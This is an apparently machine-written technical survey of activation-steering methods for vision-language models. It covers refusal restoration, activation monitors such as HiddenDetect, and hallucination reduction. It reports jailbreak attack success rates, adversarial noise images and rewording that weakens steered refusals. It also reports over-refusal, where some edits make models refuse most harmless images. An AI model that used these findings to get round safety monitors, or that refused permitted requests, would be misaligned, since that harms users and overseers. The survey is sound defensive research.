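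### Shifts copied from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower dataset, also shifts its activations. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues asked whether they could measure that shift and add it to the original model's activations.

They fine-tuned LLaVA on data about places, colours or sentiments, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same images. For a word such as "dog", they sorted the original model's activations into 20 clusters and treated the centre of each as a concept. If image $m$ has activation $a_m$ in the original model and $b_m$ in the fine-tuned one, the shift for concept $k$ is

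$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}(b_m - a_m)$$

where $A_k$ is the set of images in that cluster. Adding $\Delta_k$ to the original concept gives an estimate of the fine-tuned one. Once someone has computed the shifts, this step no longer needs the fine-tuned model.

The team checked the estimates by decoding each concept into its closest words. Most shifted concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned counterparts than the unshifted concepts did. Recovery was better where individual images had moved in similar directions, as one would expect of an average, with a correlation of 0.65 for the colour model. However, the test compares concepts inside the two models, so a close match does not guarantee that the original model would write the same text as the fine-tuned model.

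In their experiments on model output, Khayatan and colleagues added steering vectors at the last layer, computed as differences between groups of answers from a single model. A colour vector raised the number of captions that mentioned colours from 1,309 to 2,561. With a refusal vector, computed by presenting the same malicious content with and without an image, Qwen2-VL answered 5 of 100 harmful requests, down from 45.

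A vector that pushed answers from "yes" to "no" reduced the number of "yes" answers by 828, and accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 90.8% to 69.0%. Accuracy on other kinds of question fell by only about two points, so the vector was well targeted by the team's own standard. But it pushed answers towards "no" whatever the picture showed, much as the edits in the driving study hid pedestrians who were there.

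### A vector for each input

Parekh and colleagues' method, Learn-to-Steer, replaces the fixed vector with a prediction. For each training input $X$, the researchers write one completion that shows the desired behaviour and another that shows the undesired behaviour, both suited to that input. They run the model on each and subtract the second activation from the first to get a vector $z_X$. At run time nobody knows the right completion in advance, so they train a small network $g$ to predict $z_X$ from $c_X$, the activation of the last prompt token. The edit at every generated token is then

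$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(c_X)$$

The network compresses 4,096 numbers to 100 and expands them again. It trains on saved activations without running the VLM, so training took only 10 to 20 seconds for the safety task and about a minute for the hallucination task.

The safety test used 1,531 requests from MM-SafetyBench in which the text is harmless and the picture names the sensitive activity. The team trained on four-fifths of them and tested on the rest. In the table, the unsafe score is the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. The referral score is how often answers to legal, financial and health questions mentioned consulting a professional.

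| Edit | LLaVA-1.5: unsafe | LLaVA-1.5: referral | Qwen2-VL: unsafe | Qwen2-VL: referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.184 |
| Random vector | 0.183 | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.013 |
| Fixed vector, both behaviours | 0.161 | 0.329 | 0.093 | 0.408 |
| Fixed vector, refusal only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 0.046 | 0.316 |
| Learn-to-Steer | 0.082 | 0.395 | 0.058 | 0.592 |

A random vector cut the unsafe score by about a third in both models, so part of steering's apparent success comes from simply disturbing the model. This control makes the rest of the improvement much more convincing. Learn-to-Steer was clearly the best at referrals. For refusals, it was only slightly better than a fixed refusal vector in LLaVA-1.5 and slightly worse in Qwen2-VL. Its advantage is that it can handle different behaviours at once.

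Predicting a correction to a factual answer proved harder. For questions about whether an object was present, the desired completion contained the correct answer. On the most difficult set, vectors built from the correct answers raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 76.8% to 82.6%, but the predicted vectors raised it only to 77.8%. To always predict a vector that steers towards the right answer, a network would have to answer the question correctly itself. Refusal is easier to predict because the network needs to recognise only the kind of request.

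### A trained steering module

SteerVLM, by Siyakumar and colleagues, leaves the most design choices to a learned component. The operator writes a target prompt and a converse prompt, such as "Learning new skills is exciting" and "Learning new skills is overwhelming". A module with 0.14% as many weights as the VLM then computes how to move each token's activation towards the target and away from the converse.

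The same module operates after the attention step of each language-model layer. It receives the current activation, the activation the model would have had without steering, and the activations of the two prompts. Its first part, the steerer, uses a small attention network to propose an adjustment $s$. The second part, the gate, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the activation. The result is

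$$z = x + \lambda\,(g \odot s)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Because the module learns how far to adjust each layer, nobody has to pick one.

This flexibility requires far more training than averaging does. The team sampled 61,391 images, used a 72-billion-weight VLM to write steered answers for them, and trained the module on the resulting data for five passes, using eight high-end graphics processors. The trained module could steer towards prompts that were not in its training data. On five test topics it scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for the averaged-difference method, and human raters who did not know which method had produced each answer also preferred it. On questions about whether objects were present, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.5% to 86.4%.

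The full module scored 0.78 in this test. The score fell to 0.59 with a single gate value for all dimensions, and to zero without the gate. The judge was the same 72-billion-weight model that had written the training answers, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. The topics were also matters of tone, such as whether bright colours feel energising, so the results are little evidence of whether the module could correct a misread traffic light.

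### Editing one feature with a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far produce a vector that may carry several concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way to change one at a time. It first encodes an activation $x$ as a long list of feature values $c$, nearly all zero, and then decodes the list into an approximation of the original:

$$c = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad D(c) = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b$$

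TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to bring $D(c)$ close to $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. To steer, an engineer encodes the activation, changes the value of a chosen feature and decodes the result. Researchers have used this procedure to edit the X-ray reports that VLMs write.

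The decoded activation never exactly matches the original, even before anyone edits it. Suppose an activation is (3, 2, 0.5), and the SAE has a "knife" feature along the first axis and a "chopping board" feature along the second. With $b$ at zero, the SAE encodes the activation as 3 and 2 and decodes that to (3, 2, 0). The 0.5, which might represent a hand at the edge of the picture, is lost because the SAE has no feature for it.

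Setting "knife" to zero and passing on the decoded result gives (0, 2, 0), which removes the hand as well as the knife. The remedy is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

$$x' = x + D(c_{\text{edited}}) - D(c)$$

In the example, this gives (3, 2, 0.5) + (0, 2, 0) − (3, 2, 0) = (0, 2, 0.5), which removes the knife and keeps the hand. If the engineer changes no features, the two decoded terms cancel and the activation stays unchanged. However, the difference-only edit cannot repair a bad feature. If the "knife" feature also responds to scissors, suppressing it will affect scissors too.

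In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues measured how cleanly each feature stands for one concept. They scored a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. Individual dimensions of CLIP's own activations scored 0.01 at best, while the best sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored between 0.57 and 1. People comparing two features agreed with the score about which was more focused in 82.8% of cases. Keeping fewer features active made them more focused but lost more information. In one set of SAEs, the decoded activations captured 31.3% of the variation with one active feature and 74.9% with 50.

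They then put an SAE into LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder and set one feature at a time to a high or negative value in every patch. Another language model judged the answers. For suppression, they compared this with the usual difference of averages:

| Result | SAE feature | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

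The SAE and the difference of averages removed the concept equally often, but the SAE did much less damage to everything else. When inserting a concept, the difference of averages succeeded slightly more often (53.1% against 48.7%), but the SAE's answers followed the original instruction better.

Even so, suppression with an SAE achieved both aims in only about half of the cases. In one published example, as the team turned down the feature for knives, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and only later stopped mentioning them. Partial suppression can therefore make the model misdescribe an object. A feature for golden retrievers could prompt mentions of any dog, and some features had no clear effect on the output. The team passed on the whole decoded activation, not only the difference made by steering, so some of the unrelated damage may have come from reconstruction error.

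### Important for reconstruction, or for the task?

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Visual Sparse Steering, a method that shows how much the difference-only edit can matter. The tests used only CLIP, which classified images by finding the class name whose vector was closest to the image's vector, and involved no text generation by a language model.

Their method multiplies all the active features by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1 and adds the difference, scaled by $\lambda$. Since $D(c)$ equals $x$ plus a reconstruction error $\epsilon$, the edit works out as

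$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x - b) + \alpha\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$$

The offset $b$ is close to the average activation, so the edit exaggerates whatever makes an image differ from the average. Because the edit changes every active feature, it still introduces the error, but in proportion to $\alpha$ instead of in full. Finally, the method rescales the vector to its original length.

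On Tiny-ImageNet, the smaller of two CLIP models classified 56.6% of images correctly. Replacing its activation with the SAE's reconstruction reduced accuracy to 36.3%, or to 39.5% when the features were amplified first. Adding only the difference between these two reconstructions to the original activation raised accuracy to 58.1%. Across three datasets and both models, this edit improved accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points without using any labelled images.

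The team attributes these modest gains to amplifying all the active features, which exaggerates irrelevant details along with those that determine the label. An SAE learns to reproduce activations, so it gives large values to whatever accounts for much of an activation. That may be the background or the texture, even when the label depends on something small, such as the colour of a bird's beak.

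To estimate what better feature selection could achieve, they looked up 50 similar training images and amplified the features that distinguished one class from the others. With the true labels of those images, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, rose by as much as 21.4 points. Steering with the same labels but no SAE raised it by 20.2 points. Most of the improvement evidently came from the labels, so the experiment is a poor measure of how much the choice of features matters. The argument for selecting features by task still holds, because SAE training doesn't identify which features a task needs. The strongest feature in a chest scan, for example, may not be the one that matters for the diagnosis.

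The reconstruction error can also be used to decide when to steer. A low error makes an edit more trustworthy, although it doesn't ensure that the edit helps. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three datasets and applied it to others. On photographs of aircraft, which the SAE reconstructed badly, steering cut accuracy from 24.9% to 18.6%. They then turned steering off for images whose error exceeded a threshold, and the strictest threshold restored accuracy on aircraft to 24.9%. The same threshold still allowed steering on 54.2% of satellite images, where accuracy fell from 31.6% without steering to 30.4%.

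### What the methods cost to run and maintain

| Method | Data needed | Extra work per answer | Can a person interpret the edit? | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-derived vector | A few sentences, plus labelled questions for tuning | One addition per edited token | Partly, from the concept's name | Recompute if the text-only model changes; retune in any case |
| Fine-tuning shift | Images and a fine-tuned copy of the model | One addition per edited token | Partly, from the closest words | Measure the shifts again, perhaps after new fine-tuning |
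| Learn-to-Steer | Inputs with desired and undesired completions | One small network per input | Poorly | Recompute the vectors and retrain the network |
| SteerVLM | Tens of thousands of images with steered answers | A module in each layer, plus extra model passes | The prompts, but not the adjustments | Retrain the module |
| SAE feature | Many unlabelled activations, and descriptions of features | Encoding and decoding | Best, if the feature is clean | Retrain the SAE and describe its features again |

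SteerVLM takes the most computation to run, because it needs the activations of both prompts and of the unsteered model. Siyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less efficient than fine-tuning. SAEs take little computation to run, and Visual Sparse Steering added less than 0.1% to CLIP's. Most of the computation for SAEs goes into training them and describing their features. Kravets and colleagues note that training one public collection of SAEs took about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3, and that describing the features again for even a 2-billion-weight model would take about half a million requests to a language model.

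Their own method, VISTA, avoids that work by reusing a text SAE that other researchers have already trained and labelled. They retrain only the VLM's projector, penalising visual tokens that the SAE cannot reconstruct. Text features can then describe patches of an image, and an engineer can subtract "dog" and add "cat" at chosen patches. The team reports that VISTA outperforms the best methods that edit the vision encoder by 35% at removing objects and 47% at replacing them. However, retraining the projector changes the VLM's weights, so earlier tests of the VLM no longer apply. With the smallest language model, retraining also slightly reduced performance on general tests.

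Even light fine-tuning can make an existing steering vector unreliable. Khayatan and colleagues compared LLaVA before and after fine-tuning and found that some concepts had changed only slightly, while others had disappeared or become different concepts. The differences grew with further training. Recomputing a vector after an update may take minutes, but checking that the new vector is safe takes longer because the layer, the strength and any condition for steering all need to be tested again on the updated model.

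## Can steering restore refusals that images weaken?

Refusal is a good test for these methods because the language model inside a VLM has often learned to refuse harmful requests before it is connected to a vision encoder. The combined model answers many of the same requests when they come with an image. Steering is an attempt to restore the refusals without retraining.

### How an image weakens refusal

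In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (ACL 2025), Liu, Shang and colleagues measured how much images weaken refusals in three VLMs. They used 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset, each with a harmless photograph that was not needed to answer the request. They repeated the test with a blank image or a written caption in place of the photograph, and with the request alone. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged unsafe.

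| Input | LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion weights) | LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |
| Request and caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Request and photograph | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Request and blank image | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |

A blank image raised the unsafe rate about as much as a photograph did, while a caption conveying much of the photograph's content made little difference. The presence of visual tokens thus seems to matter more than what they depict. The effect was smaller on a second set of 330 prompts that people had written to get round refusals. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model gave unsafe answers to 12.73% of these prompts on their own and 21.52% with a photograph.

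To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues recorded the activation of the last input token at the last layer and plotted these activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed a separate group from text-only inputs. They suggest that the language model learned to refuse within the text-only range of activations and that an image pushes activations out of that range. The plot can't establish this, since the two groups might differ in ways unrelated to refusal. A stronger test is to move the activations back toward the text-only range and see whether the refusals return.

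### Moving activations back to the text-only range

Replacing the activation with the one for the text alone would throw away the picture. The team's method, CMRM, uses an image without content to estimate only the unwanted part of the shift:

$$h^{*} = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Here $h_o$ is the activation for the request with its real image, $h_t$ is the activation for the text alone, and $h_c$ is the activation for the text with a meaningless image. When $\alpha$ is 1, the result equals $h_t + (h_o - h_c)$, which is the text-only activation plus what the real image adds beyond a meaningless one.

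Suppose $h_t$ is (4, 1), $h_c$ is (1, 1) and $h_o$ is (1, 3). The corrected activation is (4, 3). Its first coordinate is back at the text-only value, and its second keeps the two units that came from the picture. (A later equation in the paper subtracts the vector instead of adding it. That would push the activation further away, so it is presumably a misprint.)

The correction is applied to the last token at every layer. One version computes $h_t$ and $h_c$ for each request, which requires extra passes through the model. Another needs less computation because it uses a single direction per layer, taken from a set of examples. For VLSafe requests with photographs, the smaller LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate fell from 61.53% to 3.15% with the per-request version and to 5.41% with the single-direction version. Its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to about 66%.

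These results show that the correction restores refusals, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. The model usually refuses a harmful request given as text alone but often answers it when an image is added, so for such requests the difference $h_t - h_c$ is close to an ordinary refusal vector. The correction might work for that reason, whether or not the text-only range matters.

Retraining is also a strong alternative. Fine-tuning the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model on a safety dataset cut its unsafe rate to 2.03% or 0.23%, depending on the training recipe. Its ScienceQA accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original.

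### AutoSteer: intervening only when the risk is high

CMRM edits every input. In *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed AutoSteer, which first estimates whether a request is harmful and steers the model only if it appears to be. They tested it on LLaVA-OneVision and on Chameleon, which processes images and text in one network without a separate vision encoder.

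AutoSteer begins by choosing a layer to monitor. The team wrote pairs of harmful and safe sentences with similar wording and subtracted one activation from the other, which gives a difference $v_i^{l}$ for pair $i$ at layer $l$. The safety-awareness score of a layer is the average cosine similarity between these differences:

$$S(l) = \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\ \cos\big(v_i^{l}, v_j^{l}\big)$$

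If two pairs give the differences (2, 0) and (3, 0), the score is 1 because both point the same way. If they give (2, 0) and (0, 2), the score is 0, and the layer has no consistent direction for harm. The highest scores were at layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision and layer 24 in Chameleon. The score measures whether harm is easy to read at a layer, which is all AutoSteer requires. It doesn't measure whether the model uses that information.

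The second step uses a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, to estimate the probability of harm from the chosen activation. Wu and colleagues trained it on 3,000 harmful requests from VLSafe and 3,000 safe ones constructed for comparison.

If the probability is 0.5 or less, the model runs as usual. Above 0.5, AutoSteer switches on a "refusal head", a matrix $W$ that the team trained to make the model produce a fixed refusal. It changes the vector $e$ that the model uses to score each possible output token:

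$$e' = (I + \varepsilon W)\,e$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and $\varepsilon$ is the steering strength. Strictly speaking, this edits the output vectors and not the activations. But the score for a token is the product of $e'$ with the last activation $h$, and

$$h \cdot (I + \varepsilon W)\,e = \big((I + \varepsilon W)^{\top} h\big) \cdot e$$

so the effect is the same as applying a linear edit to $h$.

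The team compared AutoSteer with the same refusal head left on for every input. The table's first four rows give attack success rates (lower is better), and the last two give accuracy on general visual questions. All figures are percentages, and each test used 500 items.

| Test | LLaVA-OneVision: unsteered | Always on | AutoSteer | Chameleon: unsteered | Always on | AutoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
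| VLSafe | 60.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 67.8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| ToViLaG+, harmful text | 44.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| ToViLaG+, harmful image | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 29.3 | 43.7 |
| ToViLaG+, both harmful | 30.0 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 56.1 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| RealWorldQA accuracy | 61.8 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| MMMU accuracy | 48.4 | 47.8 | 48.4 | – | – | – |

AutoSteer cut attack success sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, but it helped less in Chameleon when only the image was harmful. There, attack success fell from 52.0% to just 43.7%, because probes could not reliably recognise harmful images at any of Chameleon's layers. Conditional methods like AutoSteer fail when the model doesn't represent the danger clearly enough to trigger steering.

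The evidence for intervening selectively is weaker than it appears. In LLaVA-OneVision, the always-on edit reduced correct answers by five out of 500 on RealWorldQA and by three on MMMU. AutoSteer, which intervenes selectively, avoided these losses but let through 9.6% of attacks that combined harmful text and images, compared with 1.2% for the always-on edit. Selectivity should help most on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but neither benchmark consists of such requests. Chameleon's accuracy on RealWorldQA, 6.0%, is too low for the test to show much damage from steering.

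The probe's scores also don't give a graded measure of risk, because nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. One request scored 0.0007, yet the judge rated its answer unsafe. Raising the steering strength didn't always help. In one published example, a moderate strength made a harmful answer more detailed, and high strengths garbled Chameleon's text.

### Editing a dictionary of concepts

AutoSteer's refusal head pushes every risky request towards the same refusal sentence. DACO, which Luo, Yang and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, edits many concepts at once so that the model can still give a useful answer.

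The team took about 15,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and found the 50 captioned images that best matched each one. They subtracted the average activation on poorly matching images from the average on the matching ones to get a vector for each concept. A larger VLM then rated the concepts as desirable or undesirable for safe answers.

DACO uses these vectors to initialize an SAE before training and to label its features afterwards. A feature counts as undesirable if it points in nearly the same direction as the average of the most undesirable concepts. At run time, DACO cancels the undesirable features and adds a fixed amount of the desirable ones, then adds only the resulting change to the original activation. It edits five middle layers while the model generates its first 50 tokens.

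Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on JailBreakV, a collection of attacks on VLMs, and scored its answers on a scale where 1 means the judge considered every answer safe. The model scored 0.543 without steering, 0.622 with a safety instruction in the prompt, 0.675 with simple addition of concept vectors and 0.841 with DACO. Its accuracy on MMMU fell from 54.6% to 52.1% with DACO and to 44.1% with simple addition. The team took the steering strengths for simple addition from earlier papers, so careful tuning might narrow the gap with DACO.

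The gains were larger in two other models. LLaVA-1.6's safety score rose from 0.203 to 0.803, and InternVL3.5's rose from 0.649 to 0.970, although InternVL3.5's MMMU accuracy fell by more than four points. DACO increased the time per generated token by about 15%.

### Removing harmful directions from images and text separately

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, treat harmful images and harmful words as separate problems. Their method, CARE, also appeared at CVPR in 2026. It selects the visual and text tokens most relevant to an attack and collects their activations on malicious and benign inputs. For each type of token, it then looks for directions $u$ that satisfy

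$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

The matrices $C_m$ and $C_b$ describe how activations vary on malicious and benign inputs, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of malicious to benign variance along the direction $u$. If the variance is 9 on malicious inputs and 1 on benign ones, $\lambda$ is 9 and $u$ is a good candidate for removal. If both variances are 9, $\lambda$ is 1, and removing $u$ would damage activations on benign inputs as much as on malicious ones.

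CARE selects the 256 directions with the highest ratios and removes them from the feed-forward output in the middle layers. To limit the damage, it adds back part of what a typical benign activation has in those directions. It does this separately with the image directions and the text directions, then blends the results.

The team tested what each part contributes in Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last two columns give results for photographs with added noise that the team optimised to provoke toxic text or compliance with harmful instructions.

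| Edit | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Noise, toxic text | Noise, harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00 | 36.29 | 61.11 | 73.18 |
| Random directions | 22.30 | 36.10 | 64.35 | 73.10 |
| Image directions only | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.51 | 27.45 |
| Text directions only | 10.71 | 26.73 | 46.13 | 30.17 |
| Both | 6.55 | 8.72 | 4.60 | 10.68 |

Steering along random directions had no benefit here, unlike in Parekh and colleagues' experiments. The choice of directions matters for CARE, and both sets of directions contribute. The results for LLaVA-OneVision are less reliable, because its unsteered attack success rate on JailBreakV is 45.71% in the main results but 22.03% in the ablation, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

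Fu and colleagues also offer a theorem that limits the remaining malicious component to $1 - \lambda$ times the original, where $\lambda$ is the smallest ratio among the removed directions. Both components are measured as squared lengths, so neither can be negative, but $1 - \lambda$ is negative whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Directions with ratios above 1 are exactly the ones worth removing, so the case for CARE rests on the experiments.

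### Refusing according to a policy

Operators don't all want models to refuse the same requests. A biology homework assistant, for example, might have to decline questions about any other subject, however harmless. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) describes CR-VLM, a method for configuring refusal to fit such policies.

An instruction in the prompt often fails to make a weakly trained model refuse, so comparing activations with and without the instruction gives a poor refusal vector. One method instead appends the beginning of a refusal, such as "Sorry,", to questions outside the policy and subtracts the activations for the same questions without it. A small network then learns to turn the original activation into the steered one for these questions and to leave it unchanged for permitted ones. Another training term keeps the average edits for the two groups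 perpendicular, so that the network does not apply the same shift to every question.

When only biology was permitted, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 refused 95% of out-of-scope questions and 0.5% of permitted ones. Without the perpendicularity term, it refused 97% of the permitted questions too. With a prompt instruction instead, it refused no questions, and after fine-tuning on the same 400 examples, it refused 54% of out-of-scope questions. When only mathematics was permitted, it refused 97% of out-of-scope questions and 9.5% of permitted ones.

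All the policies concerned academic subjects, which are probably easier to tell apart than harmful and harmless requests. The study is good evidence that steering can enforce a topic boundary, but it did not test whether steering stops dangerous answers.

Yang and colleagues also warn that steering can make a model neglect the image. An edit to later text tokens can outweigh the visual information, and whether the model refuses then depends mainly on the words. If a policy forbids identifying medicines and someone asks "What is this?" about a photograph of a pill, only the picture shows that the policy applies. To counter this neglect of the image, the team used images without any text to measure how activations differ between permitted and forbidden images, then trained the network's edits to point in the direction of that difference. In a test with images and blank text, leaving out this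 training step noticeably weakened refusal. The test does not show whether the steered model still describes permitted images correctly.

### Monitoring without editing

An operator can also read safety signals from the activations without changing them, as Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) do in *HiddenDetect*. They collect words that models often use in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and build a vector with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. At each layer, they convert the last token's activation into a score for every word and compute the cosine similarity between these scores and the vector. A high value means the activation already resembles the start of a refusal, even if the model goes on to answer.

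HiddenDetect uses a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers that best distinguish the two. For a new request, it adds up the similarity across those layers and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold. The operator can then issue a fixed refusal, send the request for human review or apply a steering edit.

The same measurements help explain why images weaken refusal. The refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers in attacks with generated images than in direct requests. Attack success rates were also higher when the signal peaked later. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that combining the image with the text takes up some of the network's layers, leaving fewer in which a refusal can form.

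AUROC measures detection quality as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four datasets, HiddenDetect reached 0.922 with LLaVA, 0.903 with CogVLM and 0.826 with Qwen-VL, while the best competing method reached 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721. With Qwen-VL, HiddenDetect would still score the harmless request higher in about one pair in six.

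AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would face. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the threshold catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, the monitor would flag 90 harmful and 4,995 harmless ones. Reviewing these flags would take a lot of work, and if they triggered refusals instead, most of the refused requests would be harmless.

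### Where the safety signals are

HiddenDetect finds the clearest signals in the middle layers of the language model, and the 2026 results of Fu and colleagues broadly agree. In LLaVA-OneVision, malicious and benign activations began to separate around layer 16 and were furthest apart at layer 17. The signal was more distinct in the feed-forward steps than in the attention steps. Editing the middle layers also worked best, though by a small margin. In Qwen2.5-VL, the average attack success rate was 11.5% for edits to middle layers, 12.1% for early layers and 13.8% for late layers.

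*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (Karamat, Hassan and Chamon, 2026) measured the angles between activations and found instead that safe and unsafe inputs were furthest apart in the early layers of the language models in Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL2.5-4B. The discrepancy may come from the measure, the models or the inputs, so it is unwise to copy a layer number from one VLM to another.

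They also examined the vision encoder, where signs of harmful images first appear. At layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-4B's encoder, safe and unsafe inputs separated clearly along one direction. Steering along that direction in layers 18 to 20 barely changed the refusal rate for unsafe inputs, which was 84% without steering and between 80% and 84% at every steering strength. The same kind of edit had far more effect in layers 7 to 10. An engineer could therefore reasonably detect harm at one layer and steer at another.

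### Refusing harmless requests

Any of these edits could lower attack success by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Tests for over-refusal therefore use harmless requests that look suspicious. In one example from MOSSBench, a user asks for a brochure presenting a beach as a family destination, and the photograph includes cigarettes. Qwen2.5-VL commented on smoking with both simple addition and DACO, but it went on to write the brochure only with DACO.

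| Study and edit | Harmless test inputs | Refused without steering | Refused with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, DACO | MOSSBench | 9% | 11% |
| Luo and colleagues, simple addition | MOSSBench | 9% | 18% |
| Fu and colleagues, CARE | OR-Bench-1k | 15.1% | 21.9% |
| Karamat and colleagues, early vision layers | Safe images from UnsafeBench | 32% | 88% |
| Karamat and colleagues, late vision layers | Safe images from UnsafeBench | 26% | 91% |

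DACO raised refusals only slightly, and by less than a safety prompt, which raised them to 22%. The two edits by Karamat and colleagues each brought refusal of unsafe inputs to 96%, but they also refused harmless inputs, so that figure alone makes them look like a better defence than they are. The late-layer edit, which enlarged activations instead of moving them along a direction, refused only 8% of ordinary captioned photographs, so testing on easy examples can hide most of this over-refusal. General-knowledge tests can miss it too, as accuracy on 100 questions stayed at 44% under the same edit.

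Conditional steering and NullSteer, the null-space method of Zhu and colleagues, are both meant to limit over-refusal.

### What refusal scores fail to show

Refusal scores depend on the judge. On MM-SafetyBench, one automatic judge gave the unsteered Qwen2.5-VL a safety score of 0.442, and another gave it 0.652. DACO raised both scores greatly, but a smaller difference between methods could disappear under a different judge. A low attack success rate also doesn't distinguish clear refusals from off-topic or garbled responses, since a judge may count all three as safe.

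The score applies only to the requests in the test, as they were worded. In September 2026, researchers reported that rewording requests raised the average harmful-answer rate of steered models from 7.43% to 18.36%. Test data that resembles the training data can make the problem worse. Wu and colleagues, for instance, trained AutoSteer's probe and refusal head on VLSafe requests, then used other VLSafe requests as one of their main tests. The score also applies only to the configuration tested, because steering added later for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusal.

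For physical safety, the most important omission is that none of these studies measured how often steering makes a model refuse or wrongly describe harmless images that look alarming. A photograph of a wound, a surgical instrument or a person lying in the road may resemble the violent images in a safety dataset, but a nurse or an emergency dispatcher needs an answer about it. An operator would have to collect such images from its own work and compare the model's answers with and without steering.

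## Can steering reduce invented content or make a model abstain?

A model that answers a request can still describe things that aren't in the picture. Given a photograph of a street, it may mention a bench because streets often have benches. This is called object hallucination, and the medical equivalent is reporting a finding that isn't on the scan. Several steering methods try to suppress this. Others try to make the model abstain, which means declining a harmless question because the image can't settle it. A model that mentions fewer objects may leave out real ones, and a model that abstains more often will turn down some questions it could have answered.

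### Counting invented objects

CHAIR is the usual score for captions. It compares the objects in each caption with labels that people have already attached to the image, and it comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose one photograph shows a person, a dog and a bench, and its caption mentions all three plus a frisbee that isn't there. A second photograph shows a car, a truck and a traffic light, and its caption mentions only the car and the truck. One of the six objects mentioned is invented, so $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is about 17%. One of the two captions includes an invented object, so $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 50%. The captions mention five of the six real objects, so recall is 83%.

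If the first caption had ended after mentioning the dog, both CHAIR scores would have been zero and recall would have fallen to 67%. The shorter caption would not have made the model any better at distinguishing a frisbee from empty grass.

POPE tests models with 27,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", on three image collections. Some questions are about absent objects, which are either random, popular (common in the collection) or adversarial (often found alongside the objects in the picture). POPE scores don't depend on caption length because the model writes no captions, but they can change if the model becomes more likely to answer "no" in general.

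### Shorter captions and rarer words

Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye and colleagues introduced VTI, an early steering method for reducing hallucination, in 2024. VTI compares activations on an image with activations on randomly masked copies of it, finds the main direction of difference, and adds that direction while the model runs. It changes activations in both the vision encoder and the language model.

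Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, looked at what else VTI changes. As they increased its strength, hallucination fell, but the captions also became steadily shorter. To find out why, they fed the model the same fixed text with and without steering and computed a margin at each step $t$:

$$m_t = \max_{y \neq \text{end}} z_t(y) - z_t(\text{end})$$

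Here $z_t(y)$ is the model's score for token $y$, and "end" is the marker that finishes the answer. A small margin means the model is close to stopping. VTI lowered the margin throughout the caption, so steered captions tended to end sooner.

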